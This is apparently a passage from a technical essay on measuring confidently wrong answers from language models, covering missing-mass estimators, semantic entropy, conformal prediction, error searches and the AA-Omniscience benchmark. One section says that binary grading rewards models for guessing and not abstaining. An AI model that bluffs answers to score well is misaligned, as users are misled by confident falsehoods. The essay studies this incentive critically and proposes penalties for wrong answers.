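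The 4% would nevertheless be a poor estimate of confident errors. A false theorem that appears in 20,000 of 30,000 lists has a high probability in the model's output, but new falsehoods are mostly ones with a very low probability, such as a theorem that appears in a single list. Confident errors are therefore more likely to be among the falsehoods that have already appeared. The question mix is also unusual, since few users ask for lists of theorems, and the prompt does not let the model stop early when it runs out of names it is sure of.

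The name check would cause further errors in both directions. A real theorem too obscure for the databases would count as a falsehood, and obscure theorems are especially likely to be singletons. If 10,000 of the 24,000 singletons were real, the chance of a new falsehood would be 2.3% instead of 4%. The check can also accept names it should reject. The third most common "theorem" from Mistral-7B was "List of Theorems", which presumably passed because a page with that title exists. And the check would miss cases where a model names a real theorem but states it wrongly.

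### How many answers a model could give to one question

A count over one fixed prompt says little about a user's particular question. For that, a tester can ask the question several times and see how much the answers vary. A common score for this is semantic entropy. To calculate it, a program groups answers with the same meaning, usually by checking whether each implies the other, and computes

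$$H=-\sum_i \hat p_i\ln\hat p_i,$$

where p̂ᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. The score is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they become more varied. Detectors treat a high score as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Sampling is expensive, so researchers typically draw about ten answers, which can easily miss rarer meanings and make the entropy too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, correct for this by estimating how many distinct meanings the model could give, which they call the semantic alphabet size. If n answers have k distinct meanings, f₁ of them seen once, the Good–Turing estimate of that number is

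$$\frac{k\,n}{n-f_1}.$$

This formula is undefined when every answer is different, because the denominator is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, based on a graph in which each answer is a point and the connections show how strongly the answers imply one another. The second estimate can count two similar answers as something between one meaning and two, but it can fall below the number of meanings already seen. The combined estimator uses the larger of the two estimates, or the graph-based one if every answer is different.

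McCabe and colleagues tested the correction on five models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Because the true entropy is unknown, they measured error against an estimate from 100 answers that also used the model's own probabilities. The correction reduced the average squared error by 31% to 64% compared with the uncorrected entropy from ten answers. They then ranked the methods by how well they separated wrong answers from right ones. Three methods were statistically tied for first place. Two of these simply estimated the number of meanings, and both did better than semantic entropy itself.

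McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, address a different weakness. With small samples the Good–Turing estimate often takes extreme values, for instance 1 when every answer is different. SENECA instead looks for a missing mass m that is consistent with its own consequences. Suppose that v meanings are still unseen and share the missing mass equally, and that the seen meanings have their observed shares scaled down to make room. One can then calculate how much probability a new sample of n answers would miss on average, and SENECA chooses the m for which this equals m itself:

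$$m=(1-m)\sum_i\hat p_i\big(1-(1-m)\hat p_i\big)^n+m\left(1-\frac mv\right)^n.$$

A separate estimator supplies v. In simulations with ten draws from populations of 20 to 50 types, the typical error of the uncorrected entropy was 0.81–1.39, depending on the shape of the distribution. SENECA's was 0.49–0.60, the lowest of the eight methods for every shape.

The improvement in detecting wrong answers was much smaller. McCabe and Huang tested five models on six sets of questions and scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. SENECA did better than ordinary semantic entropy, but so did four older entropy estimators, and the five scores differed by at most about 0.00055. A variant of SENECA that uses the graph-based estimate came third overall, behind the graph-based estimate itself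 and the combined method from 2025.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, concentrate on even smaller samples. Their estimator, SHADE, also combines counts with a graph, but how it combines them depends on the estimated missing mass. When this is low, SHADE takes a weighted average that relies mostly on the counts. When it is high, SHADE moves towards the larger of the two estimates, on the assumption that both are probably too low. Measured against the number of meanings in 100 answers, SHADE's estimates from five answers per question had an average error of 2.86, compared with 4.18 for counting the meanings seen and 3.52 for a combination of counts and graph like that of McCabe and colleagues.

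With five answers, SHADE also had the best average AUROC, 0.694, compared with 0.671 for uncorrected entropy. With ten answers, SHADE stayed at 0.694 and uncorrected entropy rose to 0.705, although SHADE still estimated the number of meanings more accurately, so a better estimate of that number does not necessarily make a better detector. Kunitomo-Jacquin (2026) proposes another correction, evidential semantic entropy, which reserves some weight for meanings not yet seen and some for uncertainty about how the seen ones relate.

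The most recent method is a correction to the Good–Turing estimate itself. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, point out that in a small sample one singleton more or less can change the estimate a lot. They therefore pull it towards 0.5, the least committed value, and pull harder when singletons make up more of what the sample has found. If M is the Good–Turing estimate and F is the share of the observed probability that belongs to singletons, the corrected estimate M′ satisfies

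$$\ln\frac{M'}{1-M'}=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,\ln\frac{M}{1-M},\qquad \alpha=100\,e^{-F}.$$

In an example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, a model answered the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" fifteen times. It gave six different countries, three of them once each, so the Good–Turing estimate is 3/15, or 0.20. The correction raises this to 0.204, closer to the true value, which they assumed to be 0.21. With their settings, the correction is always this small and can never raise an estimate of 0.20 above 0.206. Their 360 experiments used artificial distributions and word counts from Shakespeare and Google's text collections. On the artificial distributions, the corrected estimate of the missing mass was about as good as the ordinary one. They did not test whether the correction helps to detect wrong answers.

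### Ten varied answers and ten identical ones

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving one answer six times, a second twice, and two others once each. There are two singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 2/10, and the estimated number of meanings is 4 × 10/8 = 5. The model could probably give answers that did not appear in the sample. Now suppose it gives the same wrong answer all ten times. There are no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 0 and the estimated number of meanings is 1.

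The newer corrections barely change the first result and do not change the second at all:

| Estimate of the missing mass | Answers split 6, 2, 1 and 1 | Ten identical answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good–Turing | 0.200 | 0 |
| SHADE | 0.199 | 0 |
| SENECA, assuming two unseen meanings | 0.167 | 0 |
| SENECA, assuming five unseen meanings | 0.249 | 0 |
| Vipulanandan and colleagues | 0.202–0.206 | 0 |

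McCabe and Huang proved that SENECA's estimate is exactly zero whenever all the sampled answers agree. The correction by Vipulanandan and colleagues multiplies the logarithm of the odds, so it leaves odds of zero at zero.

A model that gives the same answer ten times might still give a different one if asked again. If all other answers together had a probability of 26%, a sample of ten would miss them about 5% of the time, so a cautious tester could use 26% as an upper bound on the missing mass. With 100 identical answers, the bound would fall to 3%. But the extra samples only make it more certain that the model will repeat itself. A model that always gives the same wrong birthday has a missing mass of zero, so even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would not reveal the error.

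All these methods measure the spread of a model's answers. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that models "can be confidently wrong" and that varied answers need not be errors. One of their test sets includes a question with 722 acceptable kinds of answer, so a model that knew the subject well could give ten different correct answers.

Variation among repeated answers is still useful for detecting when a model is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so the Good–Turing estimate after three answers is 1, its highest possible value. Repeated sampling is well suited to finding such known unknowns. It is less suited to finding unknown unknowns, which are wrong answers that the model repeats, because the repetition makes the estimate misleadingly low.

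The difference matters for estimating R_t, the share of questions that get a confident wrong answer. Suppose a model counts as confident when the probability of its most likely answer exceeds 90%. Repeated sampling can estimate how often the model is confident. That share is an upper bound on R_t, since every confident error is also a confident answer. But if a model is confident on 60% of questions, R_t could be anywhere between 0 and 60%, and narrowing this range requires checking some of the answers against the truth.

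### Reserving room for an answer not yet seen

Conformal prediction, a general method for attaching guarantees to a model's predictions, uses such checks. It gives a set of answers, rather than a single one, that contains the right answer with at least a stated probability, such as 90%. To choose the sets, it needs a calibration sample of questions with known answers, drawn from the same mix as the later questions. It does not require the model's own confidence to be calibrated.

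The right answer may not be among those sampled from a language model. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) handles this by allowing the set of answers to include an extra entry, "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model has not yet given. A set with this entry always counts as containing the right answer but is not very informative, so the method is designed to use the entry as rarely as possible.

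Their method first decides how many times to ask each question. The aim is to keep asking as long as one more answer would reduce the missing mass by a worthwhile amount. If the possible answers have probabilities pᵢ, the expected missing mass after n answers is the sum of pᵢ(1−pᵢ)ⁿ, and one more answer reduces it by

$$\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^n\approx\frac{2f_2}{n^2},$$

where f₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. The approximation works because the expected value of f₂ contains almost the same sum, multiplied by the number of ways to choose two positions out of n. With the answers split 6, 2, 1 and 1, f₂ is 1, so an eleventh answer should reduce the missing mass by about 0.02, from 0.20 to 0.18. Noorani and colleagues choose the stopping threshold on part of the calibration sample, so that the average number of queries stays within a budget.

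The estimated reduction is zero when all ten answers are identical, because there seems to be nothing left to find, and when all ten are different, because one more would make little difference to a very long list. In both cases it makes sense to save the queries for other questions.

The method then scores each entry. An answer that the model has given scores 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" scores 2 minus the estimated missing mass. Entries with lower scores enter the set first, so answers already seen take priority over "everything else". For each calibration question, the method records the score of the right answer, or of "everything else" if the model never gave the right answer. For a 90% guarantee, it chooses a cut-off so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. The set for a new question contains every entry that scores at or below the cut-off.

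Suppose the cut-off is 1.85. For the question with answers split 6, 2, 1 and 1, "everything else" scores 1.8, so the set includes it as a warning that the right answer may be missing. For the question with ten identical answers, "everything else" scores 2, so the set contains only the one wrong answer. The method can therefore still give a confident error without warning, but the calibration limits how often this happens. If the model repeated a wrong answer on more than 10% of the calibration questions, the cut-off would rise to 2 and every set would include "everything else".

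On average, at most 10% of questions from the same mix get a set with neither the right answer nor "everything else". This puts an upper bound on one kind of confident error, which no measure of spread could do. The bound comes from the known answers in the calibration sample, so it would hold even if the missing-mass estimates were poor. Those estimates make the sets more informative.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic word problems, questions about dates, and descriptions of geometric shapes. On the arithmetic problems, with a target of 95%, the sets contained the right answer or the extra entry 95% of the time, and only 16% included the extra entry. When they adapted two earlier methods to allow the same entry, 61% and 70% of the sets included it. These tasks test reasoning, so the results don't show how often sets would include the extra entry for questions about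 rare facts.

### Why an average guarantee can fail on rare facts

Like calibration over a whole set of questions, this guarantee can hold even when the failure rate is high in a small group. Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions, 950 about common facts and 50 about rare ones, and promises that 90% of its answer sets will contain the right answer or "everything else". Suppose also that the model repeats one wrong answer on 40 of the 50 rare questions.

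| Questions | Number | Sets that keep the promise | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common facts | 950 | 893 | 94% |
| Rare facts | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 903 | 90.3% |

The service has met its guarantee overall, but a user who asks about a rare fact gets a set of wrong answers, with no warning, 80% of the time.

If a fraction α of all sets may fail and a group makes up a share g of the questions, the failure rate within the group can be as high as α/g. With α at 10%, a group that makes up 20% of questions could have a failure rate of 50%. A group that makes up 10% or less could fail every time, so the average guarantee puts no limit on its failure rate. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% on the 50 rare questions through the average alone, the service would have to set α at 0.5%.

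The method does not necessarily do this badly on rare questions. If the model gave a different wrong answer each time, the estimated missing mass would be high and the sets would include "everything else". The guarantee would then hold for rare facts too, although the sets would be little more informative than "I don't know". The danger is that the model repeats the same wrong answer to a rare question, because the method is then least likely to add "everything else".

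A service could instead calibrate separately on rare questions, which would give a guarantee for those questions alone. It would need to identify them in advance, but popularity data are a poor guide to which of two little-known people appears more often in training text. It would also need known answers for a sample of them. To set a cut-off that could exclude an answer, the method needs at least nine such questions for a 90% guarantee and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee.

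In the example, separate calibration would make the sets valid but of little use. The model repeats a wrong answer on 80% of rare questions, so the cut-off for this group would almost certainly be 2, and every set would include "everything else". Users would get the same warning on the 20% of rare questions the model could answer correctly as on the other 80%.

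## Errors that models make with high confidence

When a model repeats a wrong answer, its output shows no sign of the error, so someone has to check the answer against the truth. Researchers first studied this problem in classifiers, programs that sort images or texts into categories, and the term "unknown unknown" entered machine learning through that work. According to Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, people usually check only the images that a classifier is unsure about, so they miss its confident errors.

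### Paying people to find confident errors

*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, turned the search for these errors into a paid game. Maurer and Bennette (2018) report in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* that players submitted web pages they thought would fool a hate-speech classifier. Their pay was set by a formula that rewarded confident mistakes from a variety of sites. According to the NYU Center for Data Science, the game was based on the idea that people are much better than programs at guessing where a data set has gaps.

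The game can show that a classifier makes confident errors, but not how often. Players looked for pages likely to fool the classifier, and nobody knows how many pages they considered and rejected. A hundred winning pages could come from a classifier that is wrong about one page in ten or one in a million.

### Searching for errors with a limited number of checks

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of what to check, so a person only has to supply the right label. Their method relies on confident errors being clustered. For example, the classifier that mistook a white dog for a cat gets white dogs in general wrong, so finding one error helps locate others.

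The search covers all items the classifier put in one chosen category, such as "cat", with confidence above 0.65. A program first divides these items into groups, each with a short description, such as a list of image patches that its members share. It gives priority to groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence scores, and it adds groups until every item belongs to one.

The method then treats the groups as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. It checks one random item from each group, and after that it always picks the group with the highest value of

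$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}}.$$

Here ū_i is the average reward from group i so far, N_i is the number of checks in that group and N is the total number of checks. A confident error earns a reward of 1, minus a small deduction for the labelling work. The square root is large for groups with few checks, so the search keeps returning to them. Each check removes an item from its group, which changes the share of errors left, so the method gives older results less weight as the group shrinks.

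Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on two sets of sentences about films, a set of Amazon reviews, and 25,000 photos of cats and dogs. They let the search check up to 20% of the confident predictions. Errors were distributed less evenly across their groups than across random groups of the same sizes, with 32–37% lower entropy. On the photos, the search often checked white chihuahuas and brown dogs but rarely checked white cats, which the training data had included. It also collected more reward than checking items at random or checking those least like the training data.

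### Why a successful search does not give an error rate

Suppose a classifier confidently labels 10,000 photos as cats. The labels are wrong for 60% of one group of 1,000 photos and for 2% of the other 9,000, so the classifier made 780 confident errors, a rate of 7.8%. A search with 500 checks might spend 450 on the first group and 50 on the rest, and find 271 errors. That is 54% of the checks, about seven times the true error rate, because the search was designed to look where errors are common.

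The 271 errors do give a lower bound, since at least 2.7% of these 10,000 labels must be wrong. Someone who recorded which group each check came from could do better by weighting each group's error rate by its size:

$$0.1\times0.60+0.9\times0.02=7.8\%.$$

But this estimate uses only 50 checks to represent 9,000 photos, so its standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. A random sample of 500 photos would give a standard error of 1.2 points. The search can also stop checking a group because the first few checks happen to find no errors, which makes the estimates for such groups too low on average. These problems make the search a poor way to measure the error rate, even though it is good at finding errors.

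### Counting only the errors that confidence does not predict

If a calibrated classifier is 90% confident in each of 100 labels, about ten of them should be wrong. Maurer and Bennette object that a search that finds these ten errors has revealed only that the classifier's confidence is accurate. They propose comparing the number of errors found with the number that the confidence scores imply:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_x(1-c_x)},$$

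where c_x is the confidence in label x and the sum covers all labels checked. A ratio of 1 is what calibration predicts, and a higher ratio is a sign of overconfidence. Here are three invented searches with 100 checks each:

| Confidence of the labels checked | Errors expected | Errors found | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 66% | 34 | 36 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 98% | 2 | 10 | 5.0 |

Searching at 66% confidence finds the most errors but almost no overconfidence. Maurer and Bennette found this problem with a search method that Bansal and Weld published in 2018. Checking the labels with the lowest confidence above 0.65 scored higher on the method's own measure of success than the method did.

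Their own search gives a reward of ln(1/(1−c)) for an error made at confidence c, which is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. It also favours errors that are spread out over the data. They tested it on versions of the same four data sets, with 100 checks per run. On the photos, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's method and 1.6 times that of the bandit search, which did no better than checking the least confident labels. On the two sets of film sentences, where most of the overconfidence was just above 0.65, all the methods did about equally well.

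The same idea divides R_t, the share of questions that get a confident wrong answer, into two parts. Let c be the confidence in an answer, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$R_t(\mu)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(1-c)\,\mathbf 1\{c>t\}\big]}_{\text{implied by the confidence}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(c-a)\,\mathbf 1\{c>t\}\big]}_{\text{excess}}.$$

A tester can estimate the implied part from the confidence scores, without checking any answers. Suppose a model answers 600 out of 1,000 questions with more than 80% confidence, and its average confidence on these is 90%. The scores imply 60 errors, or 6% of all questions. If the tester checks 100 of the 600 answers at random and finds 25 wrong instead of the expected 10, the excess is 15% of the confident answers, or 9% of all questions. R_t is the sum of the 6% and the 9%, about 15%, with a standard error of 2.6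 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the tester chooses the answers at random. A high ratio from a guided search is evidence that the model is overconfident on some questions, but it doesn't measure how much overconfidence there is overall.

The excess is the right quantity for someone who sees the confidence score and can plan for the errors it implies. People who see only a fluent answer get no warning of those errors or of the excess, so all of R_t matters for them.

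### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

Language models can be confidently wrong even about facts they reproduce correctly in another setting. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned versions of these three models, and the larger Gemma-2-27B. They took their questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

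The researchers first asked each question plainly, after three example questions with answers. They counted a fact as known only if the model's most probable answer and five randomly sampled ones all matched the reference answer. When they asked the known questions again after an irrelevant introduction, the model got some of them wrong. In one version of the introduction, a child wants help with a school project. In another, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test that they only need to pass, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes.

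Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty in these wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and the semantic entropy of repeated answers. For each measure, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the certainty threshold that minimized the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts were above the threshold.

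Many of these confident errors recurred under both introductions, so they were not just random slips. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both. Random sets of errors of the same size had an overlap of 8%.

The prompts featuring the child and the two students are rather artificial, so *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) added more ordinary ones. The three base models (those without instruction tuning) gave wrong answers to 3–14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six. Even telling a model to be accurate did not prevent this. Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when instructed to stick to facts.

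The *HACK* study also tested whether known and unknown facts differ inside the model. The researchers shifted the model's activations towards the pattern typical of right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5–7% of those on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports their classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

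For the certainty measurements, they used 56 everyday prompts. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were above the certainty threshold. The table gives these shares for three of the models:

| Certainty measure and questions | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability, TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| Probability, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
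| Probability gap, TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| Probability gap, Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.7% |
| Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% | 24.0% |

The 43% figure covers only errors on questions whose answers the model knew, so it is neither an error rate nor the share of all errors that are confident. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B knew the answers to 31% of the questions, got about 9% of those wrong with everyday prompts, and was certain in about 40% of these cases (using the probability measure). Multiplying the three figures gives confident errors on about 1.1% of all questions, and the same calculation for TriviaQA gives about 0.6%. If the grading is right, these are rough lower bounds on R_t for the two benchmarks, because they leave out confident errors on questions whose answers the model did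 not know, including the 64% of Natural Questions that it never answered correctly.

### How strong the evidence for these errors is

Some of the answers counted as errors are probably correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints one example from each of six models. In one, the question is who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the model said Molly Parker, who played the mother in the 2018 remake. In another, the model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. This is the standard term in ecology, but the reference answer is "biodiversity".

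Marking right answers wrong matters more for confident errors than for errors in general, because the model is likely to have been confident in those answers. *HACK* checked 40 supposed hallucinations by hand and found only one that was essentially correct. This suggests that such mistakes are rare among the errors as a whole, but a sample of 40 contains few confident ones.

The thresholds are also lower than the word "certain" suggests. For Mistral-7B with the child's introduction on TriviaQA, the threshold was a probability of 0.5. About 20% of the model's 691 errors, or roughly 138, were above it. The model also gave 18,916 right answers across all levels of certainty. At least 20% of those must have been above the threshold too, since otherwise a threshold of zero would have put fewer answers on the wrong side. So at most about 3.5% of the answers above the threshold were wrong. A calibrated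 model could be wrong on nearly half of its answers at a probability just over 0.5, so by Maurer and Bennette's standard this model did not make too many confident errors.

This does not show that Mistral-7B is well calibrated, because Simhi and colleagues selected questions that it could answer. But it does mean that their experiments are weak evidence about how common confident errors on known facts are, though they are good evidence that such errors exist and recur.

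Instruction tuning seems to make models more confident in their errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5; after tuning, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The table partly hides this change because it uses a different threshold for each model. Model size made little difference, since Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B.

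### Popular wrong answers

When a model has learned the right answer but gives a wrong one, something must have made the wrong one more probable. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) investigated whether popularity plays a part. They asked six models who directed films, who performed songs, and where basketball players were born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page about it. They measured how closely an answer is tied to the subject of the question by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. Confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

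The median counts for GPT-3.5's wrong answers, and for the right answers to the same questions, were:

| Questions | Popularity of right answer | Popularity of wrong answer | Articles tying subject to right answer | Articles tying subject to wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film directors | 21 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Song performers | 31.5 | 39 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Players' birthplaces | 75 | 186 | 1 | 1 |

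Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right one or more closely tied to the question. The evidence for popularity is clear for birthplaces, where the wrong city was more popular than the right one in 69–79% of errors across the other five models. For films and songs, the wrong answer was more popular in only 44–64% of errors. That is little sign of a preference for popular names, because the figure would be about 50% if wrong answers had the same spread of popularity as right ones. The wrong answer was more closely tied to the subject in 33–47% of errors on birthplaces, but in only 5–16% on films and songs.

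The link with confidence is better supported. Models were more confident in wrong answers about films and songs when more articles mentioned both the subject and the answer. A film's producer, for example, often appears in the same articles as the film, so a model may confidently name the producer as the director. After controlling for the popularity of the subject and the answer, the correlations were 0.18–0.50 for films and 0.14–0.66 for songs. They were no weaker in larger models of the same family. For birthplaces, the correlations were close to zero, probably because so few articles mention both a player and a city that the counts hardly vary.

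When asked for players' birthplaces, a type of rare fact, GPT-3.5 was right 35% of the time, but its average confidence was 79%. That confidence implies an error rate of 21%, and the actual rate of 65% was 3.1 times as high. The questions weren't chosen by a guided search, so this ratio is a fair estimate of overconfidence on this set, though it includes answers at every level of confidence. The model also kept giving the same wrong cities, so the number of different wrong answers was only 13% of the number of errors.

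Ni and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlations, so they do not prove that popularity causes the confidence. The Wikipedia counts are only a proxy for the training data, which the researchers could not see. Such proxies are least reliable for obscure subjects. Page views, for example, were least reliable for little-known people.

Ni and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and all three popularity counts. On balanced test sets, this lowered the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254, though recalibrating the original confidence without popularity data lowered it to 0.305. The counts mainly helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration alone barely helped with that.

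### Right answers that a model computes but does not give

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for correct answers inside models that had answered wrongly. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and only the last layer's result determines the next token. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's result to show which tokens already rank highest at that layer.

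Researchers gave 500 questions from PopQA to each of eight models with 1–8 billion parameters. They counted a right answer as readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight decoys. The decoys were answers to other questions of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces, so a model could not pass just by giving city names high scores.

When the models' final output did not favour the right first token, the logit lens could still identify it from the models' layers in 23–42% of cases. Two other methods of reading the layers identified it in 33–43% and 27–31% of cases. Some of these successes must be luck, since a random choice between the right answer and eight decoys would succeed 11% of the time. A control method trained on randomly chosen answers succeeded in 10–15% of cases. The logit lens and the other two methods all agreed in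 only 10–16% of cases, so the share of failures with a readable right answer depends heavily on the method.

Other experiments in the paper fit with the results of Simhi and colleagues. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. When they copied an intermediate state from the successful run into the failed one, the model chose the right first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying a state from a different question worked in at most 12% of cases. The model had evidently computed something specific to the fact, but only one of the formats led it to the right answer. The percentages are imprecise because each model had only 18–45 such pairs of runs.

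The researchers also raised the final score of the right first token to a level typical of successful answers. The model then chose that token in 83–92% of failures, but the complete answer was right in only 31–38%. The high percentages are not evidence that the model knew the facts, because the experimenter must already know the right answer to make the edit, and in matched comparisons the edit worked no better when the right answer was readable.

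Ruscio and Thompson did not test how confident the models were in their wrong answers. The models may have been hesitant in most of the readable failures, so the share of these failures gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on R_t. The failures do show one way a model can fail on a fact it has some information about.

### Why counting missing facts leaves out many of these errors

Some confident errors come from gaps in the training data. The classifier's training data had no white dogs, and a language model can only guess a player's birthplace if its training data doesn't include it. The missing mass estimates how often such questions come up in the training mix, but not how confident the guesses will be. For example, the model can assign a high probability to a famous city even though it has no data on where the player was born.

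Other facts are in the training text, but the model has not learned them well enough to recall them. Most of the nanochat model's failures on Natural Questions were of this kind. When GPT-3.5 got a player's birthplace wrong, the median number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both the player and the right city was one, so many of those errors may be of this kind too. The Good–Turing estimate covers only facts that never appear in the training text, so it leaves out errors on facts that appear once.

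A count of missing facts would be even less able to detect the errors that Simhi and colleagues found. A model that gives the right answer six times out of six has almost certainly learned it from its training text, so the missing mass for these questions should be close to zero. The models still answered up to 14% of them wrongly when the prompt changed. Adding new facts to the training data would not directly address these errors. Repeating the same prompt may not reveal them, since the model can repeat its wrong answer. A detector trained on the model's internal states might catch some.

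A count of missing facts can therefore help set a lower bound on R_t, if the tester also knows how often the model is confidently wrong about those facts. It cannot provide an upper bound, however complete the training text is. To get an upper bound, the tester has to check a random sample of the model's confident answers, including answers to questions it has answered correctly before.

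## AA-Omniscience: measuring how often models answer when they do not know

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their makers, asks models several thousand short factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Because the right answers are known, the test can directly count confident errors, in the looser sense of wrong answers from a model that was free to abstain. A typical question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a case that the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963. The right answer is Faulkner County. A model loses a point for answering "Polk County" but loses nothing for admitting it doesn't know.

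### Writing and grading the questions

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, produced the original 6,000 questions with a program based on GPT-5. The program took facts from authoritative and recent publications and turned them into questions with one short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number. It then revised vague questions and dropped those it couldn't repair. For example, it turned "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tested knowledge of one web page rather than Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough.

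The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. All are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

Models answer without a search engine or any other tool. They are told to give only the answer, or to make clear that they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the heating value of coal coke, for example, 24.8 million Btu per short ton is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is right.

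A guess that comes with an admission of ignorance therefore never counts as an error. But a model that is 60% sure can hardly say so when it may give only the answer, so it has to state the answer flatly or abstain. In ordinary conversation, models would probably hedge some of the answers they get wrong in this test. Because the benchmark doesn't record confidence, its count of wrong answers is an upper bound on R_t for this mix of questions at any threshold t, but it gives no lower bound on errors above a threshold such as 75%.

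### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues, whose 2025 paper also contains the singleton-rate theorem, point out that abstaining is never the best strategy under such grading. A model with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p if it answers and zero if it abstains. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Companies choose and train models partly by their test scores, so they end up rewarding guessing.

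The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The penalty of t/(1−t) points described earlier makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, so a penalty of k points sets a confidence target of k/(1+k). Penalties of 1 and 9 set targets of 50% and 90%, respectively. The text of the paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but this is a slip, since their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 67%.

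AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Its main measure, the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower this threshold to 33%. Part of their reason is that a model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025.

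Kalai and colleagues also want testers to state the penalty in the instructions, which AA-Omniscience doesn't do. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure is following the instructions, but it misses the points it could have gained from answers it was 50–90% sure of. The net score therefore depends on how much a model knows, how well it judges its own knowledge, and whether its default level of caution suits a penalty of 1.

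### Wrong answers per 100 questions

The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. If c answers are correct, i incorrect and p partly correct, and the model abstains a times, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is meant to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so its denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 70% means that the model answered 70% of the remaining questions incorrectly, not that 70% of all its answers were wrong.

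The share of all questions that get a wrong answer, w, is the figure comparable to R_t. It follows from any two of the published numbers. Writing A for accuracy, S for the net score and H for the hallucination rate, all as fractions,

$$w=A-S=H(1-A)=\frac{H(1-S)}{1+H}.$$

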